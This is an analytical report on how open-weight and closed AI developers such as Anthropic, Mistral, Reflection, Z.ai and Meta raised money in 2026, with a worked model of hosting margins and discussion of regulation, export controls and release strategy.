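In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Its valuation exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's latest valuation was then $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue, what it would earn in a year at its current rate, had reached $47 billion.

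In October, Anthropic published a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

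Anthropic then earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter. It priced its IPO at $83 per share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which relays a CNBC report. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the base offering was 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion, and that the price rose 17% on 19 November, the first day of trading. The first-day price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, which implies roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic receives only part of the $81 billion because some existing shareholders also sold shares.

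Investors paid a record sum for their shares, on terms that were also unusually good for the founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board.

Anthropic didn't urgently need to raise money through a public offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion. But it had also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing.

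### What open-weight developers have raised

Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

Reflection, a New York company that two former Google DeepMind researchers started in March 2024, was valued at $25 billion by April 2026. It didn't release its first model, Beam, until October (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). It has signed contracts for $7.3 billion of computing, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's commitments.

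Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July. By then it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, according to 董 in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* later reported negotiations at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the amount at $5 billion to $6 billion. Both figures come from talks, so they are less certain than the others in the table.

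| Developer | Main models | Date | Capital raised | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, but also publishes the gpt-oss weights | Latest as of June 2026 | Share offering likely in 2027 | $852 billion | No audited accounts public |
| Anthropic | Closed | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion, annualised |
| Anthropic | Closed | November 2026 | About $81 billion, partly for existing shareholders | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $33.2 billion in nine months |
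| Mistral | Open-weight | September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | None given with the round |
| Reflection | Open-weight | April 2026 | No amount given with the valuation | $25 billion | None given with the valuation |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight | Before July 2026 | $2 billion | $12 billion | None given with the round |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight | September 2026, in talks | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion before the investment | None given with the talks |

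Google, Meta and Nvidia also publish the weights of some of their models. They can fund this from their other businesses, so their AI work has no separate valuation to compare.

Anthropic's valuation was about 20 times its annualised revenue in May and about 22 times in November, based on third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Reflection was valued at $25 billion before it had released a model. Investors are clearly willing to pay high prices for companies that plan to publish weights, although they may have invested mainly because of the founders.

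### Why published weights are hard to earn from

A closed developer decides who may sell access to its model. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies need Anthropic's agreement to offer Claude. If Anthropic published Claude's weights under a permissive licence, the three companies could offer the same model without paying Anthropic.

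Any other company with enough chips could also host the model. The hosts would all sell an identical product, so customers could choose the cheapest. A host that charges much more than the cost of computing will lose business to one that charges slightly less. The hosts can accept a thin margin because they didn't pay to train the model, but the developer still has to recover that cost.

The traffic a developer needs in order to recover it is

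T = F / (s × m)

F is the cost of training the model. T is the total traffic from all hosts, in millions of tokens, and s is the share of that traffic that the developer serves itself. The developer's margin on each million tokens, m, is the price minus the cost of computing. The invented figures below illustrate how the two business models differ.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
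| Training cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Price per million tokens | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Cost of computing per million tokens | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Developer's margin | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Developer's share of traffic | 100% | 25% |
| Traffic needed to recover the training cost | 50 trillion tokens | 2,000 trillion tokens |

The open-weight model needs 40 times as much traffic to recover its costs, because the margin is a tenth as large and the developer serves only a quarter of the users. A lower price should attract more use, but probably not 40 times more. If customers would use 25 trillion tokens a month at $3.00 and three times as many at $1.20, the closed developer would recover its costs in two months and the open-weight developer in almost 27.

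By then the model would be badly out of date. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months. To recover the cost within a year, the open-weight developer in the example would have to serve about 56% of the traffic. This is possible, because a developer can offer its model on the first day and knows best how to run it efficiently, but a cloud company with its own chips and existing customers is a strong competitor.

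The closed developer's $2.00 margin could also shrink. If another company publishes an equally good model, some customers will switch to it, and the closed developer may have to cut its price. Distillation could make this happen sooner. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that copying its models could let competitors launch cheaper products.

PitchBook's analysts think the difficulty of switching to another model protects Anthropic better than its lead on benchmarks. Customers have built its programming tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to test and release software and to check that it complies with their rules, and replacing the model means reworking those systems. The analysts accept that open-weight models are narrowing the gap on benchmarks but argue that these models don't replicate this integration.

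This makes business harder for open-weight companies in a way the formula leaves out. Mistral promises that its customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". That is a good reason to buy from Mistral, but investors value Anthropic partly because its customers would find it troublesome to leave.

### Other ways to pay for training

Since selling tokens is difficult, open-weight developers sell services around the model. Thinking Machines runs Tinker, a platform on which customers pay to fine-tune models. It offers Inkling there and also publishes the full weights. Customisation should support a higher margin than plain hosting, because each customer needs something different. However, 董 notes that Amazon and Microsoft also offer fine-tuning on customers' own data, and nothing prevents them from using Inkling's weights.

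Mistral sells more of what a large company needs, including tools for building AI agents and training custom models, and it has its own computing capacity. More than 125 large companies are customers, including Airbus and HSBC. Because Mistral owns the computers, it can earn the hosting margin that would otherwise go to a cloud company. But data centres are expensive, and work for individual clients probably grows more slowly than sales of access to a popular model.

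A developer can also delay publishing the weights. In the example above, six months of exclusive sales at $3.00 would earn the developer $300 million, three times the training cost. It could then publish the weights without worrying much about rival hosts. This works only if no equally good open model appears in the meantime. Customers who want to run the model on their own computers would have to wait.

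A restrictive licence is another possibility. As described earlier, Moonshot and Alibaba seek a share of revenue from companies that host their models. If the rival hosts in the example paid 10% of their revenue, the developer would receive 12 cents for each million tokens they served. Its average income per million tokens, across all traffic, would become

0.25 × $0.20 + 0.75 × $0.12 = $0.14

It would need about 714 trillion tokens of traffic, down from 2,000 trillion. If the price stayed the same, the hosts would still make 8 cents per million tokens.

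A developer that charges hosts royalties loses the EU AI Act's open-source exemption from some documentation duties. That burden is too small to justify giving up the royalties, which would bring in $81 million a year at 75 trillion tokens a month. The bigger problem is that a host can switch to another open model whose developer doesn't charge a royalty.

Governments both buy from AI developers and invest in them. Reflection agreed in May to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War, five months before it released one. In Europe, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's September round. Luxembourg and the French public investment bank Bpifrance also took part. Governments may want open weights because no foreign company can switch off such a model. But they may also just want a national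 champion, so public support for Mistral is only partial evidence that they support openness.

### Money from chip and cloud companies

Chip makers have a reason to finance open models even if they lose money on the investment. When a good model is free to download, more companies want to run one, and each of them needs chips, which can increase the investor's sales.

Several of these investments fit this logic. Nvidia has backed Mistral and Reflection, and in the talks that Dina describes it would supply about half of Thinking Machines' new money, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips, led Mistral's last two funding rounds. Some of the money quickly returns to the chip industry, since Reflection's largest computing contract, worth $6.3 billion, is for access to Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data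 centre.

Companies that sell computing also invest in closed developers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put a total of $26 billion into Anthropic's share offering, according to the Milwaukee Sun. Amazon and Google each already owned a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic buys computing from most of these companies. A chip maker profits from any popular model, so it has little reason to prefer open or closed ones, except that open models make its customers less dependent on a few large laboratories.

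Relying on such investors carries a risk for an open-weight company. A developer with Anthropic's revenue could probably replace one of its backers, but Thinking Machines would find that much harder if Nvidia decided it could encourage demand more cheaply by publishing its own models. Nvidia already publishes some, and its Nemotron was the most used American open model on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, when Forlini checked the ranking in October.

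### Does regulation explain the gap?

Anthropic's valuation rose by about half a trillion dollars between its May round and its November offering, although it probably had more regulatory trouble than any other company. During that period, the Commerce Department forced its two most capable models offline for 19 days, and the company remained in court with the Pentagon. This suggests that regulation did not matter a great deal to investors.

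*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and of investigations or enforcement that its competitors might escape. Anthropic also listed as risks the White House's review of models before release, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the possible return of export controls. Zhou adds that Anthropic thought new controls could last longer than June's or cover more models, and that strict Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries.

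These warnings don't show how much regulation matters, because companies list almost anything that could go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding it. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and people still bought the shares. Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines are private, so they have no equivalent document to compare.

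The share price is better evidence, but it has limits too. Anthropic might have been worth more without its disputes in Washington. It set the $70 to $78 range after the November elections, when heavier regulation already seemed more likely, so pricing above that range doesn't mean investors dismissed the danger of regulation. The price has also moved a lot, for reasons that are hard to separate. It fell below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, but Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put it about 45% above the offer price by 4 December.

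Regulation could still hold back open-weight developers more than closed ones, but existing duties cost too little to explain much of the difference in investment. Employing 50 compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost a company $20 million a year, well under 1% of what Mistral raised in September. A company that has just released its first model may well fall below the revenue threshold for most duties in California and New York.

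Investors may worry more about future rules. If they see a 20% chance that the United States will ban publishing powerful models' weights, and expect such a ban to halve Reflection's value, that risk should reduce its valuation by about 10%. Without the risk, Reflection would be worth about $27.8 billion instead of $25 billion. Anthropic would then be worth 54 times as much as Reflection instead of 60 times, so even a serious threat of a ban accounts for little of the gap.

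Inkling provides a small test using a rule that already exists. The model has 41 billion active parameters, and Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens. The European Commission's short formula gives

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

This is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Inkling probably falls under the Act's heaviest duties. Within two months of Inkling's release, investors were discussing a valuation more than three times the company's previous one. The duties evidently didn't deter them, although they may have expected most of the company's business to be outside Europe.

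Comparing funding rounds can also fail to show that regulation has discouraged start-ups from releasing open weights. A start-up that keeps its model closed for fear of liability raises money as a closed developer, so anyone who looked only at the funding of open-weight companies would conclude that regulation had done no harm. A survey of founders might reveal such decisions, but a study of similar start-ups before and after a change in the law would be better.

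Some government action has probably increased investment in open weights. Public money went directly into Mistral's round. Officials in Washington want American alternatives to Chinese models, which helps Reflection attract agencies and investors. The June order against Anthropic may also have helped by making hosted access look less dependable. Mistral made independence central to its September announcement, but European companies had worried about depending on American technology long before June, so any effect of the order on the round is speculative.

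### Revenue, age and performance

Revenue is the most obvious alternative explanation. Between May and November, Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% while its annualised revenue rose by about 45%. This is what one would expect if investors mainly cared about sales, though two observations can't establish a rule. Safety measures did account for some of the slowdown in sales. Mowshowitz calculates that third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, which was slow growth by Anthropic's standards, and thinks the storage of customer data for Fable was one cause, along with disappointing models and competition from OpenAI. Nolan reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue this year came from customers it later found breaking its rules. On nine months' revenue, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. A developer that can't see how people use its weights doesn't have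 to turn such customers away, but it usually isn't paid for their use either.

Age also matters. Anthropic was founded in 2021, Mistral is about three years old, and Reflection is younger still. In the first half of 2025, when Anthropic was about four, it earned $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of what it earned a year later. The open-weight companies may be at an earlier stage of similar growth. But OpenAI is older than all of them and had fallen behind Anthropic by May, so age can't be decisive.

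Open-weight developers in the West also have weaker models. In Reflection's own tests, Beam matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from July that its developer had already replaced. Inkling trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as some Chinese ones. Customers can run those Chinese models by paying only for computing, so Reflection and Thinking Machines can't charge much more unless a customer wants an American model. Forlini reports that large companies are moving towards open models to control their data and costs, but this demand doesn't automatically produce revenue for the developer.

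These explanations are connected, because money buys computing power, which produces better models, which bring in revenue and then more money. Closed developers are ahead at every point in this cycle, but the evidence is only a correlation between being closed and being well funded. It can't show how much of the lead came from keeping weights private, let alone isolate the effect of a particular law. The argument that openness reduces revenue is stronger than the correlation because competition between hosts is a clear mechanism, but the size of the effect in the example depends on invented numbers.

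OpenAI could eventually provide a better comparison, because its closed and open-weight models share the same management and investors. It has filed confidentially for its own share offering, which is likely in 2027. If its prospectus separates the costs and benefits of gpt-oss from those of its closed models, investors will be able to see what the company gained from developing both.

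## Capital and chips for Chinese open-weight developers

Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax, which publish the weights of many of their models, both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They therefore have to publish financial accounts, unlike Mistral and Reflection. Z.ai's market value was about $71 billion at the end of August, nearly three times Reflection's valuation in April. Chinese developers seem to find it easier to raise money than to get computing power.

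### Two listings in Hong Kong

Z.ai offered more than 37 million shares at HK$116.20 each, hoping to raise about HK$4.35 billion ($558 million), according to the investment research platform Smartkarma. MiniMax raised $619 million, and its share price doubled on the first day of trading. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) takes this as a sign of confidence in the commercial potential of China's open models.

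The table uses Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
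| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |

Each company spent more than twice its revenue on research and development. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was about 63 times that of the two combined. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows a 2025 loss of $1.87 billion on revenue of $79 million. The adjusted loss was $251 million, which excludes items such as changes in the value of its preferred shares.

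Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that Z.ai's platform had annualized revenue of $1.6 billion in August (the month's revenue multiplied by 12), 60% more than in early July. Although anyone can download Z.ai's models, investors valued the company at about 45 times that amount on 31 August, compared with about 22 times annualized revenue for Anthropic in November.

These figures make it hard to argue that publishing weights puts investors off, but they don't prove that investors like openness. Small, fast-growing companies often have a high ratio of market value to sales, and a single month's sales are an unreliable basis for calculating one. Z.ai sold only about 8% of its shares in January, and a small supply can push up the price. The price has also been volatile. The company was briefly worth more than HK$1 trillion in June, but by the end of August its shares had fallen about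 60% from that peak.

The gross margins fit the earlier argument about hosting better. Z.ai kept 24.6% of its API revenue after the direct costs of providing the service. In the invented example in the previous section, the open-weight developer kept 17% and the closed one 67%. But Z.ai also roughly doubled its average API price between January and August while use of its platform grew more than fortyfold, which would be surprising if rival hosts could easily undercut it. One possible explanation is that the other hosts were also short of chips. Another is that Z.ai had about two months without competition from them on GLM-5.3, which it released in August but whose weights seem to have become public only in October.

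### Parent companies, backers and the state

Moonshot and DeepSeek are private and don't publish comparable accounts. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early models. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had spent about $800 million on roughly 36% of Moonshot, although the two companies' models compete. A developer with a backer like these can give away its weights for some time without showing that doing so makes money.

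ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps its leading models closed, which helps to separate the effect of openness from that of nationality. It can pay for them from its advertising business, much as Alibaba pays for Qwen from shopping and cloud computing. But Alibaba publishes many of its models, so a rich Chinese parent company can support either approach. ByteDance also publishes some small models, and Luong notes that one of them, a video-captioning model built on Qwen, was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

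Some Chinese government support is specifically for open models. National plans have promoted open-source AI since 2017, and the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in it. Other support doesn't depend on openness, so ByteDance could benefit from it as much as Moonshot. Officials subsidise customers' use of AI models, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concludes that government support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but wasn't the only cause, and that it may not last.

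### Limits on American investment

The US and Chinese governments both restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Investors must notify the Treasury if a company's models were trained with more than 10^23. Stricter limits apply to some uses, such as military ones.

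Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash gives an idea of what these thresholds mean. It has 18 billion active parameters, and the company trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, so the short formula used earlier gives

6 × (18 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about a third of the level at which the ban begins. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations, is above that level. The rules are based on the amount of computing used, regardless of whether the developer publishes the weights.

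The US investment rules also exempt publicly traded shares, which makes a stock-market listing more valuable to a Chinese developer. Americans who couldn't buy a stake in a private company may be able to buy its shares once they trade in Hong Kong. The index company MSCI added Z.ai to its China index on 31 August, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, and funds that track the index will normally buy the shares. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, but that doesn't stop Americans from owning its shares.

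Beijing has reportedly told Moonshot and StepFun, another start-up, to seek approval before they accept American money. Washington doesn't want American capital and expertise to strengthen Chinese AI, while Beijing presumably doesn't want foreigners to gain influence over its best developers, or to see another one leave as Manus did. Either way, Moonshot has to rely more on Chinese investors or sell shares to the public.

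These limits would hurt more if the companies were running out of money. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, enough to cover its adjusted losses for more than two years at the first-half rate. It had also borrowed $134 million from banks without collateral. However, the companies still can't buy chips that suppliers aren't allowed to provide.

### Chip controls and the November 2026 rule

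The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It partly relaxed these controls in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review. These included Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the newest chips. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to screen remote users.

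Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, with engineers in Beijing, for example, using chips in Malaysia over the internet. The rule that took effect on 19 November was written to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. Data centres already providing that much to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in some transactions for American companies.

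The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 scores 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of them. Each can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the format developers commonly use for training. If a developer achieves 40% of that, the group manages

758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

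At that rate, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about four months, and one like Thinking Machines' Inkling about 14 months. A model at the California threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The rule therefore allows developers to train medium-sized models efficiently, but prevents them from training anything near the frontier unless they can get chips another way.

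A developer can't easily avoid the limit by renting small amounts of computing power from many places. Training one model requires chips that exchange data constantly, and the rule combines the capacity of data centres linked to work as one. But separate data centres can each run a copy of a trained model to answer customers' questions, so the rule is likely to constrain training more than hosting.

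Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed the model and that the chip rule could push it into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times that size.

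People close to the companies made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect. The Moonshot forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause. But there are signs that the rule has reduced Chinese demand. Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7% within weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19.

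The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it treats open-weight and closed developers alike. ByteDance faces the same limit as Moonshot, though it probably has more chips of its own. In practice, the rule may still affect open-weight and closed developers differently. If an American company downloads Kimi K3 and runs it for American customers, the data centre isn't supplying computing to a Chinese company. Moonshot's published models can therefore keep gaining users on chips that Moonshot can't rent, while a closed Chinese developer would have to find the chips or license its model to a foreign host.

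### Does a shortage of chips encourage open release?

This difference supports a popular explanation for why so many Chinese developers publish weights. A developer that is short of chips can't serve everyone who wants to use its model, so it loses little by letting other companies serve the customers it would have turned away. Once it publishes the weights, those companies supply the computing, and the model reaches far more people than its developer could serve alone.

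In the earlier hosting example, opening the model tripled its use but cut the developer's margin to a tenth and its share of the traffic to a quarter. The table uses the same invented figures to show the developer's monthly income after computing costs, and what changes if the developer has enough chips for only 5 trillion tokens a month.

| | Plenty of chips | Chips for 5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
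| Closed | $50 million | $10 million |
| Open-weight | $3.75 million | $1 million |
| Open-weight, with other hosts paying 10% of revenue | $10.5 million | $9.4 million |

The shortage reduces the monthly cost of opening the model from about $46 million to $9 million, and a royalty like the one Moonshot and Alibaba seek would almost eliminate it. On these figures, however, opening the model is never more profitable than keeping it closed, so the developer still needs some other reason to publish.

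The example may make the argument look stronger than it is. A closed developer with few chips and many customers can raise its prices, as Z.ai did. It can also license its weights privately to a foreign cloud company, which would supply the chips without making the model public. China's draft export rules would make private licensing harder than publishing, but Chinese developers were publishing weights long before that draft.

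The timing partly supports the shortage explanation. Luong, using data from the research group Epoch AI, finds that Chinese open models first outnumbered closed ones in 2023, the year after the American chip controls began. The United States has always had more closed models than open ones. But ChatGPT also appeared in late 2022, and Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama, whose weights were public, so open Chinese models might have multiplied even without the controls. Luong does not decide whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity.

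Reputation is a simpler explanation for start-ups. Few people outside China had heard of Moonshot or MiniMax, and releasing a model that anyone can download and test is a quick way to become known. Luong argues that popular open models help new companies recruit, raise money and find customers. This also helps to explain ByteDance's approach, since it is already famous and has less to gain. Z.ai tells its shareholders that wide distribution is a "prerequisite" for learning how its model performs on real tasks. This reason is only partly convincing, because a developer doesn't see what people do with downloaded copies, though some of those people may later become customers of its API.

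Publishing weights also lets Chinese developers reach foreign customers who distrust Chinese hosting too much to send data to the developers' servers. Not all foreign customers are this wary. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, mostly from its apps and API. State policy probably reinforces these motives, but it can't be decisive, because ByteDance operates under the same policy and keeps its best models closed.

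ByteDance can't settle whether a shortage of chips leads developers to publish their weights, because it differs from the start-ups in fame and wealth as well as in computing power. Z.ai may be a better test. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February, and that Z.ai was adapting its models to Chinese chips. By August it was running them on more than 100,000 of these chips and had cut the cost of each token by 80% since the start of the year. If a shortage of chips for serving customers was the main reason to publish, Z.ai should now begin to keep its best models closed, or at least wait longer before releasing the weights. It still published GLM-5.3 in October, which suggests it had other reasons.

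## Companies that changed between open and closed release

Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have each released the weights of some models and withheld those of others. Comparing one company's decisions avoids many of the differences between developers like Z.ai and ByteDance. But a company's circumstances also change, so the circumstances of each decision matter as well as the reason the company gave.

### Meta's turn to closed models and back

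Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023 and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. That month its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). A year later he was more guarded, writing in a letter that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" because AI that surpasses people would bring new dangers (Axios, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"*, 2025).

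Meta was also rebuilding its AI work around a new team of researchers. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta began to prioritise models it could keep proprietary and charge for. The team released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would later include open models, according to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026).

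Meta published the first of these, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says that the model has 30 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, and that Meta distilled it from its larger Muse system. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026) reports that Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

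Meta kept the promise on 15 October, about ten weeks after launching version 1.2. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two stronger models, which customers could use only through the company's API and programming tool.

The terms became stricter as the models became more capable. Anyone can use Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets "many developers" use the model for free, so presumably some have to pay. The announcement also says Meta wants everyone to have "access to the best models", but it had not published Muse Wonder's weights.

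### Why Meta changed course

Legal risk doesn't explain Meta's turn to closed models very well. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for some modified copies of their models. TIME called Zuckerberg's letter defending open source "a deft political move". The governor vetoed the bill two months later, and Meta became more cautious about open releases only the following summer, after the threat from California had receded. The EU's obligations for new models took effect three days after Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, but they would also have applied to a closed model of similar power.

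The White House's exemption for open models can't explain Meta's return to open weights either. Officials told Meta about the exemption on 4 August, six days before the company published Glimmer. But Zuckerberg had already promised in April to release open models, and according to VectorShift's summary of Meta's July earnings call, Meta expected to resume some open releases soon. Meta then released Muse Wonder as a closed model, the only kind the review covers, which it would not have done if it were trying to avoid the review.

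Zuckerberg blames American policy for making open models harder to build. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that American laboratories face "many additional restrictions on training data". That may be a disadvantage against Chinese developers, but the restrictions also affect Meta's closed models, so they don't explain why Meta opened one model and closed another.

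The dates do not support a need for revenue as the explanation. On the day Zuckerberg published his cautious letter in July 2025, Meta reported excellent earnings and its shares rose 10%. A year later, Meta (2026) reported that quarterly revenue had grown 28% to $60.8 billion, but costs had grown 55% and operating income had fallen 8%. Cash flow had fallen 91% (Ortutay, 2026). Meta published Glimmer 12 days after those results. If a shortage of money had led Meta to close its models, it should have published weights in 2025 and withheld them in 2026.

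Meta may still have wanted a new source of revenue in 2025, even if it didn't urgently need one. It was spending heavily on a model good enough to charge for, and giving that model away at launch would have made the spending harder to justify to shareholders. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reports that Meta's shares jumped 6% when it unveiled the closed Muse Spark, though investors may just have been relieved that the new team had produced a model.

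Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason in 2025, and some of Meta's work is consistent with that. The company gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and tested it against its own thresholds for release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models. However, Zuckerberg has also used safety to argue for openness. His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and warns against concentrating control of AI. Reuters listed Meta's models among those involved in recent cybersecurity incidents, which would have been a reason for more caution that month.

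Competition is the explanation that best fits both changes. Llama had a middling reception, and Meta wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn their money from closed models. Muse Spark narrowed the gap, but Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reports that it still trailed both companies' leading models in programming, reasoning and writing, and that Meta was selling it as a cheaper alternative. Chinese open-weight models held much the same position in the market, and anyone could download them. Meta therefore had limited sales to lose by publishing an older version of Muse Spark, and doing so could distinguish it from its American competitors.

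Meta's test results for Muse Wonder could change this judgement. If Wonder failed the thresholds for an open release, safety would be a better explanation for keeping it closed. If it passed them and Meta still withheld the weights, the reason was probably commercial. Figures for Muse Spark's API revenue before and after 15 October would also help, because giving up a lot of revenue would suggest that Zuckerberg's stated belief in wide access mattered more than it appears to.

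### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the open release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the best closed models.

In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company had been on "the wrong side of history" about open source. In March, OpenAI announced its plan for an open-weight model. AI Frontiers attributes American companies' renewed interest in open models to R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

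In July, Altman postponed the model's release to allow further safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back afterwards. The company also fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It concluded that even this version did not reach the high-risk level defined in its own policy. For an open model, testing a version fine-tuned this way is more relevant than checking whether the original refuses dangerous requests.

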